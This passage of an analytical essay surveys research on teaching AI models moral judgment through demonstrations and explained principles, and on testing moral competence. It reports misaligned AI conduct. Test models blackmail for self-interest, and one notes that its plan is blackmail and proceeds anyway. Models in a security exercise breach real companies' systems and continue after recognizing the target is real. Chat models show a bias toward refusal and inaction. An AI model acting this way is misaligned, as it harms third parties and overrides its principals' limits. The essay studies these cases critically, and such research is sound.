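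The advice data also differed from the test in format and in who faces the dilemma, but much less in subject. To generate them, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asked for relevant principles and scenarios. The result on the broader assessment suggests that the benefit extends beyond that subject, though an overall score doesn't show how far.

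A more basic difficulty is that the reasons are text, which a model can copy just as it can copy a verdict. By reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues mean the explanation that the user sees, and they switched off the model's extended thinking in these data. An assistant that bases its advice on guilt could learn to write "not knowing will hurt him" whenever it advises a confession. If the verdict comes first, the explanation can't have influenced it in that reply. Putting the explanation first helps because it can then influence the verdict, but the model could still invent a harm to suit the answer it was leaning toward.

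The best evidence against mere copying is that the trained models changed their actions in a role that neither the advice nor Li and colleagues' chats had demonstrated. Borrowed phrases could perhaps have this effect, if a model that has just written about integrity is unlikely to continue with a threat. But the untrained model wrote that its plan could count as blackmail and went ahead, so writing the right words does not always prevent the act. A developer may not care whether a model is only copying as long as nobody gets blackmailed, but the difference will matter when a model can find respectable words for something it should not do.

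Enough demonstrations with reasons may make separate documents unnecessary. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while keeping the documents fixed. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples for similar results. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually caught up. Both methods came so close to zero misalignment that the test can't distinguish them at that point, and each data size had only one training run. For that model, at least, the documents seem to reduce the number of examples needed, but they may not teach anything that a large set of reasoned examples cannot.

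### Results from outside Anthropic

The main findings come from one company and its fellows, who know their own tests well. The closest to independent confirmation is a study from Apple and Johns Hopkins University. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) had the model Qwen 3.6-27B write its own training data from a spec adapted partly from Claude's constitution. The model wrote pairs of dilemmas that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had authorized an action, and then answered each with the spec in view. After the researchers trained it on the best of its reasoning and answers, its misalignment rate on the blackmail, leaking and murder scenarios fell from 79.1% to 3.8%.

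Training on the model's reasoning about the same spec, but with simpler prompts, lowered the rate to 11.6%, so reasoned answers achieved most of the reduction without the matched pairs. Curated safety examples from an outside source, with reasoning by another model, lowered it to 27.2%. Reinforcement learning that graded only the final responses, not the reasoning, lowered it to 9.0%. Rewarding good answers was thus nearly as effective as imitating good reasoning, although the model could still reason before it answered. The gains were smaller on a test of harmful requests to an agent with tools, where the harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8.

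In a 2026 OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. This training improved dozens of measures of good behavior, including some outside the training domains, so written demonstrations are not the only way to get broad improvement.

An earlier OpenAI study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, found little benefit from documents. Researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens from the data set published with *Alignment Pretraining*. One version trained on accounts of AIs choosing well, another on accounts of AIs choosing badly, and a third skipped this stage. After reasoning training in mathematics, code and question answering, the three differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions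 close to the documents, but their average scores were about the same when tested as agents. The blackmail scenario was a partial exception, since the model with good examples did better than the one with bad examples.

This doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, because the OpenAI models had no demonstrations of good conduct and no safety training after the documents. But it suggests another explanation for why the documents worked. On the blackmail scenario and one other test, even the model trained on bad examples did better than the one with no such training. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made AI misconduct more prominent to the model. Stories about badly behaved AIs would therefore have been a useful control in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment. If those stories had also lowered the blackmail rate, the good reasons in the original stories could not have been the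 whole cause.

Baines and colleagues, at Arcadia Impact, also repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They asked whether the documents change how a model generalizes from the cheese examples or simply teach it the opinion. Let $T$ be the strength of the opinion, with subscripts for what the model trained on. If the documents affect generalization, they should make more difference with the cheese examples than without them:

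$$(T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{cheese}})-(T_{\text{documents}}-T_{\text{neither}})>0$$

Across the six models and two values, this held clearly in six of twelve cases and marginally in one. In the other five, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. In three models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American opinions without the cheese than with it. The replication was approximate because not all the original data and scoring code were available, and it used one training run per case where Li and colleagues had used four. Even so, it makes the effect look less dependable than the original experiment did.

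### When a few examples disagree with the reasons

In Baines and colleagues' main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One version trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter that ignores price, and another on documents about clerks who maximize profit. Both then trained on 8,192 assignments where the charter and profit favored the same crew. On new cases where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. These results agree with Li and colleagues' findings, but when 164 of the examples, or 2%, favored the other motive, the figures fell to 13% and 46%.

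The formula for the odds makes this less surprising. The 8,028 ambiguous examples contribute a factor of 1. If each of the other 164 is twice as likely to come from a profit-seeker as from a follower of the charter, together they multiply the odds of a profit-seeker by about $10^{49}$. Documents about the charter would have to favor a follower by an even larger factor to outweigh this. Networks do not update this neatly, but the calculation shows why a small share of examples can determine the outcome when the rest are neutral.

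Documents gave more protection in the agentic misalignment test, where Baines and colleagues replaced some good answers with answers that went against the spec. When they replaced 2%, Qwen2.5-32B had a misalignment rate of 31% if it had trained on the documents and 65% if it had not. When they replaced 20%, the rate with documents was 67%, the same as before any of this training.

They also tested rules that the documents described but the fine-tuning examples never showed. The charter documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in one large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described these rules without worked examples, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explanation alone will cover what demonstrations leave out. However, the charter is a poor test of understanding reasons, because its rules don't follow from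 one another. A clerk who knows why crews with fewer voyages should go first still can't deduce that the last tie goes to the crew with the lower registry rank. By contrast, someone who understands why the counselor wants the sister to know about the flooding has a much better chance of handling a new case.

A developer may also learn little about a principle's effects from putting it into words. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. This change had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with how similar the two values' written descriptions were, but 0.45 with how similar the model's internal activity was when it applied them. Adherence to two principles that a constitution describes similarly may therefore change quite independently in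 training. The study didn't test whether explaining a value would make its effects easier to predict.

Models can also keep stating the reasons for a behavior after they stop behaving that way. In conversation, the charter model trained with 2% conflicting examples still endorsed the charter about as often as the one trained with none. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, a model trained by reinforcement learning often used the charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, to narrow down the crews, and then picked the cheapest. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Unlike Aristotle's patients, who listened to the doctor and did nothing he told them, these models had also been trained to act against the advice.

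For the counselor's assistant, 2% of 1,000 letters would be 20. Suppose that in 20 of her letters the counselor let a generous client keep a comfortable secret at someone else's expense, and that guilt and harm coincided in all the others. A preface on the duty to prevent harm might not offset those 20. Someone would have to find and remove them, or persuade the counselor to explain why she wrote them.

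## Whether trained moral judgment holds in unfamiliar cases

The counselor's 1,000 letters all concern awkward truths, but people who like the assistant's answers will soon ask it about other things, such as a disputed will or a friend's gambling. Critics of cloning expect its advice to get worse as the questions become less like those in the letters, while defenders of demonstrations expect it to hold up. Kutasov and colleagues' results with well-explained advice support the defenders. But refusing to blackmail someone takes little moral judgment, and studies of subtler judgments are less encouraging.

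### Same moral label, different words

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on short moral situations from two public collections, Social Chemistry and the Moral Integrity Corpus. In one example, someone reminds a coworker who crashed into their car to pay for the repair. For this situation, the data include a rule of thumb (if you crash into someone's car, you should pay), a judgment ("You should") and a moral foundation, here fairness. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority.

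Two other situations, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed," have almost no words in common but share the label "subversion of authority." Pretraining teaches a network to represent texts as similar when their words appear in similar contexts, so it represents these two as quite different, and fine-tuning has to counteract this to give them the same label. Liu and colleagues call this problem the pragmatic dilemma, after pragmatics, the study of what people mean in a situation beyond the literal meaning of their words. The counselor's assistant would face the same problem. Her rule treats the letter about the flooded cellar, a letter about damp in a house for sale, and a letter about a fiancé's gambling debts alike, but only the first two are similarly worded.

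Liu and colleagues compared this with sentiment analysis, where a model decides whether a sentence from a film review is favorable, which is usually clear from the wording. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 7,500 moral situations or rules of thumb. It learned the rules of thumb almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones, a gap that did not appear for sentiment. They then reduced every task to two labels and increased the training data from 1,000 examples to 210,000. Accuracy approached 100% on new film reviews, but it improved only slightly on the Moral Integrity Corpus and did not improve on Social Chemistry.

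Unreliable labels would produce the same pattern as a table of stored replies. Many readers would doubt, for example, that throwing a child out of his own party is about authority. Suppose annotators disagree so much about one case in five that its label is effectively random. With two possible labels, a model will still match about half of those by luck, so its accuracy on new cases cannot rise much above 90%, however much data it is trained on. A large enough network can still memorize every training label. Liu and colleagues argue from the near-perfect training accuracy that the task is not simply too hard, but this does not rule out bad labels.

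They also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write the rule of thumb or the judgment themselves. For each test situation, they drew training examples at random and ranked them by how close they were to it in the model's representation, giving less weight to examples the model had not learned well. In 91% to nearly 100% of test cases, the model assigned a higher probability, as answers to the new situation, to the answers from the more similar half of the examples than to those from the less similar half. The models thus tended to judge a new case as they had judged the training cases they represented most similarly.

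A wise adviser also treats similar cases alike, so it matters which cases the model treats as similar. Liu and colleagues checked how many of the ten most helpful training situations had the same moral foundation as the test situation. Better training methods generally did not raise that share. But this measure can't clearly separate good generalization from bad, because even in sentiment analysis, which the models handle well, only about half of the most helpful examples had the same label as the test sentence.

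One result supports giving reasons. When Mistral named the moral foundation before giving its judgment, its word overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.23 to 0.46 on Social Chemistry and from 0.07 to 0.31 on the Moral Integrity Corpus. Writing a rule of thumb first helped on Social Chemistry but slightly lowered the score on the Moral Integrity Corpus. The study is weak evidence about current models, because its most striking result came from BERT and the other models have only 7 and 8 billion parameters. If the party and the weed are similar in the relevant respect, a larger model may already represent them that way.

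### Delphi and its 1.7 million verdicts

The largest attempt to teach moral verdicts by example is Delphi, which a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington first released in 2021. Delphi reads a short description and answers with a verdict such as "it's rude". The researchers trained the 11-billion-parameter model on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). People made fewer than 1.7 million separate decisions, because the researchers produced some of the judgments by negating statements and combining actions with different contexts. They took their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for the patterns behind many people's judgments of particular cases.

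On 1,000 held-out examples, Delphi was right 92.8% of the time according to crowdworkers. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples, but this doesn't show that it had worse judgment, because it hadn't seen how the annotators used their labels. GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% after seeing up to 30 examples in its prompt, which are unlikely to have taught it right from wrong. Delphi also needed little of its training data to do well. With 0.1% of the data, about 1,700 judgments, it reached 86.9% on the full test set. Using all the data raised this to 93.2%, roughly halving the errors.

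The held-out examples came from the same collections as the training data. For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add context to simple acts. Delphi labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It labeled throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude. Whenever the context changed people's verdict, Delphi's moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the same amount. This is good evidence that the model responds to some facts that matter and does not simply look up the nearest sentence. Variety in the training data helped, as it did in the refusal and card-game experiments. A training set that included acts in context produced 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for one seven times larger that contained only simple acts.

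Delphi's failures are harder to reconcile with an understanding of the cases. It gave wrong answers to questions such as whether to commit genocide if it creates jobs. Members of the public soon found other strange verdicts in the online version. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called $15 billion wasteful. Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India normal, though people there consider it offensive. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that Delphi struggles with possibly unlawful acts, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

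Delphi's error about genocide may have the same source as its success with the bear. It learned that a good purpose can excuse an otherwise bad act. If nearly all of its examples paired good purposes with mildly harmful acts, a rule that a good purpose improves the verdict would fit them about as well as a rule that weighs the purpose against the harm. The two rules would differ only on cases like genocide, which nobody thought to include because no one needs advice about them. This is a guess, but it fits what is known about causal confusion, and it would explain how Delphi could do well on hundreds of ordinary variations and still get such an obvious case wrong.

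The researchers also checked whether Delphi affirms 38 human rights for 213 groups of people. It failed in 1.3% of the 8,094 cases, most often for poor and homeless people. When they added the word "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", failures fell to 0.2%. Delphi had probably treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, and "homeless people have the right to own property" may seem doubtful as a description. The researchers then collected about 78,000 questions from users of the public version, had annotators correct the answers, and retrained the model. Failures on the original wording fell to 0.7%. A version that combined Delphi with ten explicit moral principles did 3.7% better on deliberately difficult cases and 2% worse on ordinary ones.

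Even a perfect score would have meant only that Delphi predicts what its annotators would say. Kilov and colleagues compare such a system to one that predicts how people answer arithmetic questions and would therefore repeat the common mistaken belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Jiang and colleagues agree that Delphi is not fit to guide anyone's daily decisions.

### Verdicts that change with the question

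An assistant should give the same advice whether someone asks "Should he tell his sister about the flooding?" or "Should he keep it from her?" Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models' advice often changes with the wording. They gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. The models, unlike people, also leaned toward answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

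Both biases reappeared in logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas and in everyday stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The stories included choices between a partner and friends, which resemble the counselor's mail much more than most philosophical dilemmas do.

The final study, which compared three versions of Llama 3.1, is the most relevant to the dispute about demonstrations. The chat version was strongly biased, but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, were not. Maier told Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused the biases. So fine-tuning can make moral judgment less consistent, the opposite of what a developer hopes to get from exemplary responses.

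The comparison covers only one family of models and does not show which part of the chat training was responsible. A model that answered at random would also show no bias, so the pretrained version's consistency is not by itself evidence of good judgment. One possible cause is that a chat model sees many examples of declining harmful requests and learns to say no in other cases too, as it does in over-refusal. But nobody seems to have tested this directly for moral advice.

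Newer models still have the problem, though in a form that makes it less alarming. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on twenty dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The method separates a model's view from its attachment to a particular answer. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model favors disclosure when "yes" means disclosure, and $p_-$ the probability that it favors disclosure when "no" does. Then

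$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ is the model's stance on disclosure and $b$ its pull toward "yes", both between −1 and 1. Suppose the assistant answers "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether the man should tell his sister, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether he should keep it from her. Its stance is 0.2, which mildly favors telling her, and its bias is −0.6, a strong pull toward "no". A tester who asked only the first question would conclude that the assistant recommends silence.

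Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had an average bias of −0.91, close to the maximum. Huang traced −0.70 of it to the word "no" and the rest to the order of the options in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest reasoning setting had a bias of only −0.08 and would have passed the usual check. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, Luna was biased toward whichever answer affirmed the statement in the question, with a strength of 0.42. Every model and setting had some bias of this kind. Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had the least, but newer and larger models did not generally do better.

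These biases come largely from the answer format. When Huang asked for ratings on a scale, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 across 24 equivalent ways of asking. When the models answered in their own words, they committed to a decision in 97.5% of responses, and these decisions agreed well with the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). The wording of a yes-or-no question mattered most in dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. An assistant that writes whole letters may therefore be more consistent than Cheung and colleagues' results suggest. Libert and colleagues also used forced choices when they found large shifts under paraphrase.

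Huang's result suggests that the models' moral judgments hold up when a question is reworded, but it does not show whether they hold up in new cases. The dilemmas are well known and may have appeared in the models' training data, and only the form of the question changed. Huang also says that coherence does not establish moral competence.

### Finding what matters in an untidy story

The man may begin his letter with his sister's divorce and her new kitchen and mention the flooding only in passing. Most moral tests instead describe the act with words like "steal" or "lie", leave out irrelevant details, and end with a clear question. Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this help matters.

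In the first, six models answered 12 short cases from published data sets, and so did members of the public. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they matter, reach a conclusion and list any further information needed. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers. The analysis assigns each source of answers a strength $\beta$, with the public's answers at 0, so that the chance of source $i$ beating source $j$ is

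$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

On identifying relevant features, GPT-4o had a strength of 0.33, which means its answer would beat the human one about 58% of the time. OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also beat the human answers, by smaller margins. None of the six models did significantly worse than people on any of the five questions.

The second experiment used 12 new cases adapted from an unpublished collection of real-life stories, with the moral vocabulary removed and irrelevant facts mixed in with the relevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the human answer at identifying the relevant features fell from 53% to 41%, and DeepSeek's fell from 54% to 47%. Gemini 1.5 Flash was also significantly worse than people, at 45%, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were about level with them. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at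 weighing the features, but no model differed significantly from people at giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

For each case, the researchers chose the best of several people's answers but took each model's first. That makes the human answers look better in both experiments, so it cannot by itself explain why the models did worse relative to people in the second. The second experiment also used different raters, mostly from Britain instead of North America. GPT-4o rewrote the new cases, which may have helped GPT-4o and o1, a model from the same company. Raters may also have responded to style. Answers by professional moral philosophers were rated no better than the public's, so either philosophical training doesn't improve this kind of judgment or the raters could not recognize the improvement.

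If the result holds, it is a reason to doubt training on tidy examples. An assistant could learn from the counselor's letters to reason well about harm once someone has pointed it out, and still overlook a cellar mentioned between a divorce and a kitchen. Her replies might make this worse, because they usually open by naming the fact that matters and seldom mention the facts she decided to ignore. A developer could keep the correspondents' letters unedited and ask the counselor to say what she set aside and why. The six models Kilov and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may be much better at noticing relevant facts, but the test does not yet cover them, so neither side can cite them as evidence.

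### When an exercise turned out to be real

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases where its models faced a situation that differed from what they had been told. The company had been testing whether its models could break into computer systems by giving them fictional scenarios in which they had to find secret information on another machine. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests. Anthropic reported finding three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, in which models got into the systems of real organizations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

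The three models behaved differently. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognizing that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real computers downloaded. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. According to Anthropic, the models had received their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions.

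Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't estimate how often a model would do harm given the chance, because most of the runs may never have reached a real system. A meaningful rate would count only the runs where the model met a real target and had some evidence that it was real.

The models also had an excuse, up to a point. They had instructions to break in, and, as The State of AI reports, Anthropic argued that a realistic target is not in itself evidence of a real one, because designers of such exercises make them realistic on purpose. A person in a fire drill who sees smoke may reasonably think it is part of the drill. But a careful person doesn't need to be sure that the fire is real before checking. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $v$ the value of finishing the exercise if it is not, and $h$ the harm of going on if it is. Going on is worthwhile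 only if

$$(1-p)\,v > p\,h, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \frac{v}{v+h}$$

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the value of one more finished exercise, the model should stop once it thinks there is a 1% chance that the target is real. By this reasoning, Anthropic's argument excuses a model that had no particular reason to be suspicious, but not Opus 4.7 if it really had recognized what it was doing.

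The incidents show that Anthropic's safety training did not reliably carry over to a case where the task description was false and the harm was real. They do not show that demonstrations of good conduct were to blame, because these models had gone through several kinds of training, and practice at hacking exercises may have taught them to persist. One cannot rank the three models by their conduct, because each had a different task and different signs that something was wrong. The research model that stopped is some evidence that training can produce the right response, though a single case could be luck.

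Opus 4.7 also failed differently from the models in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment that missed the fact that mattered. It apparently found that fact and carried on, like the earlier model that noted its plan could count as blackmail. More practice at spotting relevant facts would not fix this failure. A developer could investigate it safely by repeating the exercise in a sealed environment, planting increasingly strong signs that the target is real, and recording when each model stops.

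## Whether tests can tell competence from a good copy

The research model that stopped may have weighed the harm it could do to a real company. Or it may have written what a careful security tester would write then, because its training text contains many reports by such testers, and acted consistently with what it had written. Its conduct fits both accounts. In a 2026 *Nature* roadmap for testing moral competence, Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

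Talking to a model does not settle whether it has moral competence or only imitates it. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and recommends putting one's own dilemmas to a good model to see this. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, told UAB Reporter (2026) that researchers who credit models with moral expertise assume more than that the models give plausible-sounding advice. He separates moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. Models have been trained on the well-known dilemmas and the commentary on them, so a good answer to one of those shows performance at most.

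### Questions that a copy should get wrong

An adversarial test uses a question that the model has not seen and that is likely to mislead anyone who answers by resemblance. The roadmap's example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. For instance, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son's wife can have a child, and the son would then raise his own half-brother. Words like these mostly occur together in discussions of incest, so a model that matches words may condemn the plan as incest. But the donor and the mother are not related, and nobody has slept with a relative. A competent adviser would ask whether anyone in the family felt pressured to agree and what they planned to tell the child.

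Other tests look for positive evidence of competence by changing a detail and checking that the answer changes only when it should. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap recommends substituting many such details into each question, both relevant and irrelevant. It also recommends varying the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

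Failing an adversarial question is stronger evidence against a model's competence than passing one is for it, because people publish good trick questions and the next model's training data may include them. Consistent performance across hundreds of altered details is harder to learn from published text.

Libert and colleagues show why a tester needs to change the relevant facts as well as the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the data-policy detail, which looks like acting on a principle. But it still insisted on disclosing the detail in some runs after they added facts that removed the dilemma: the legal team reported errors in the internal documents, and the customer said he would rather read the policy online. GPT-5.4 handled all the clarified cases of this dilemma correctly but was inconsistent when the dilemma was left open. Claude would therefore have done better on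 a test of steadiness alone, and GPT-5.4 on a test with only clear cases.

### What the existing tests leave out

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one ask the model for verdicts, and 52 compare its judgments with a reference answer. Sixty-six use cases fixed in advance, which later models may have trained on. Only two let the model act in a situation that changes in response, and three test whether it notices that it needs more information. Almost all present cases in which somebody has already picked out what matters. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest.

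The most serious omission for the facsimile problem is that none of the papers checks whether the model's justification had anything to do with its verdict, though 33 ask for a justification and 27 assess the quality of the reasoning. A panel of ethicists would give full marks to an assistant that bases its verdicts on guilt but justifies them well in terms of harm.

A developer can test whether an assistant's written reasoning produces its verdict without examining the model's internals. If the assistant reasons before it answers, she can replace "the cellar floods every spring" in its draft reasoning with "the cellar has been dry for years" and let it continue. If the verdict stays the same however she edits the reasoning, the reasoning did not produce it. If the verdict changes, the written reasons can affect the advice, though the original verdict may still have come from the letter alone.

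The survey's searches ended in July 2025. The number of such papers was doubling about every 14 months, so if that rate has continued, around half of the literature is now newer than the survey. Some of the newer tests address its complaints. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) assesses a model's reasoning as well as its conclusions, and Kilov and colleagues had already found that some models do worse when the relevant facts are buried. The survey's three authors all worked on Kilov's study too, so it is unsurprising that their recommendations favor tests like it.

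### Scoring answers when reasonable people disagree

Snoswell and colleagues argue that most moral problems of any complexity have no answer key like that of a mathematics test, because reasonable people disagree about them, and that taking a vote doesn't produce one. Suppose three counselors all advise a letter writer to disclose something if not knowing it will harm someone and it is the writer's place to tell. They read the same letter and disagree about whether it meets those conditions.

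| | Will not knowing harm him? | Is it the writer's place to tell? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselor A | Yes | Yes | Tell |
| Counselor B | Yes | No | Leave it |
| Counselor C | No | Yes | Leave it |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Leave it |

Each counselor's answers are consistent, but most counselors accept each of the two conditions for telling, and most advise against telling. A model that learned the majority answer to all three questions would therefore contradict itself. If it instead reasoned correctly from the majority's answers on the two conditions, it would advise telling and be marked wrong.

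Snoswell and colleagues propose that we expect models to be reasonable, as we expect of each other. A model's verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. The range alone is too easy a test, because an adviser who tells everybody that the decision is difficult and that they should follow their conscience will seldom fall outside it. Consistency is a stricter demand on language models than on most people, because a model can answer from one moral outlook today and an incompatible one tomorrow, and both answers may be within the range. Haas and colleagues add that norms differ between cultures, and suggest an international effort to write tests for each.

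The counselor's assistant is an easier case. Her verdicts on new letters are the right standard for testing whether it has acquired her judgment, even where another good counselor would disagree with her. Whether her judgment deserves copying is a separate question.

### A machine that stores every conversation

No set of questions can prove competence with the certainty of a mathematical proof. Block described a machine to show this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to that idea, being intelligent in conversation means being able to respond sensibly to anything the other party types.

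Block imagines a one-hour test. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, and a very large team of programmers lists every one in which the second party's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each reply from the judge, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

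The counselor's version is an assistant with a stored reply to every possible letter, and it would pass any test of its advice. Some philosophers resist Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent. But most people who learn that their adviser only looks up stored replies will probably agree with Block that something is missing.

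The usual reply is that nobody could build the list. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test such a machine could pass. Speech runs at about 200 words a minute, and he estimates that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which makes $\beta \approx 16.7$ bits per second. A conversation of $t$ seconds can therefore go in about $2^{\beta t}$ ways, and a store that holds $C$ bits runs out when

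$$t = \frac{\log_2 C}{\beta}$$

If the store were as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit far smaller than any particle), $C$ would be about $5\times 10^{183}$ and the machine would last 37 seconds. Each further second would require a store about 100,000 times as large. A signal also has to cross the store and return before the test ends, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. With a store one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimeter, the machine would last less than six seconds.

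No assistant has a stored reply to every possible letter either, since at 5 bits a word there are about $10^{301}$ possible letters of 200 words. Block could accept this, because he needs only the idea of a machine that did to make his point about what intelligence is. But the calculation matters for what a tester may infer. Shieber argues elsewhere that a Turing test can reveal whether a machine meets the further conditions its critics demand, and for practical purposes that seems right. If an assistant advises well on a long run of letters that nobody could have predicted, it must be working its answers out from something much smaller than a list of stored replies.

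But the guilt rule also takes far less space than a list, since it fits in one line and gives a verdict on all $10^{301}$ letters. Success on more cases than an assistant could store is therefore evidence that it has a general ability, but not that it has the right one. Testing for the right one requires letters on which it and the likely shortcuts give different verdicts. An assistant could also have stored some of the cases. If nine in ten test letters closely resemble training letters, an assistant that remembers the verdicts on those and guesses at random between the two verdicts on the rest will score about 95%.

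### Three tests for the counselor's assistant

**Paired letters.** Start with the man whose sister wants the house. In one version the cellar floods every spring, and in the other the town rebuilt the drains ten years ago and it has been dry ever since. In both, he is cheerful about keeping quiet. A second pair keeps the flooding and changes only his mood, so that he is cheerful in one letter and can't sleep in the other. With many such letters, let $q_{hg}$ be the share in which the assistant advises telling, where $h$ is 1 if not knowing will harm someone and $g$ is 1 if the writer sounds guilty. The effects of harm and guilt on its advice are

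$$E_H=\tfrac12\big[(q_{11}-q_{01})+(q_{10}-q_{00})\big],\qquad E_G=\tfrac12\big[(q_{11}-q_{10})+(q_{01}-q_{00})\big]$$

| What the assistant does | Effect of harm | Effect of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the counselor's rule | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it, but misreads harm in 10% of letters | 0.8 | 0 |
| Advises telling if there is harm or guilt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follows guilt alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gives everyone the same advice, or guesses | 0 | 0 |

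With 100 letters for each of the four combinations, chance would move the figure of 0.8 by about 0.06 either way. Each letter needs several wordings, because paraphrasing can shift a verdict substantially, and the developer should test with the settings that customers will use. Libert and colleagues ran a trading scenario at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the word choice is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at the lowest temperature and 53% at a middle one.

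If every harm in the test is a flood, a large effect of harm could still be an effect of the word "flood". The harms therefore need to vary, with examples such as a bad loan, an allergy, and a job that is about to disappear. Even then, the pairs test only the cues that someone thought to vary.

Suppose a new kind of letter comes from a woman who promised her late aunt never to sell the family piano. Nobody plays it, and her daughter needs money for college. She mentions in passing that she never told her aunt how much she disliked the piano. The counselor's rule doesn't cover promises to the dead. An assistant that focuses on the passing remark and discusses whether to confess it to the family has learned to treat every letter as a question about disclosure. A good reply might ask why the aunt cared about the piano, since she may have wanted to keep music in the family or just to keep the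 piano from a particular cousin.

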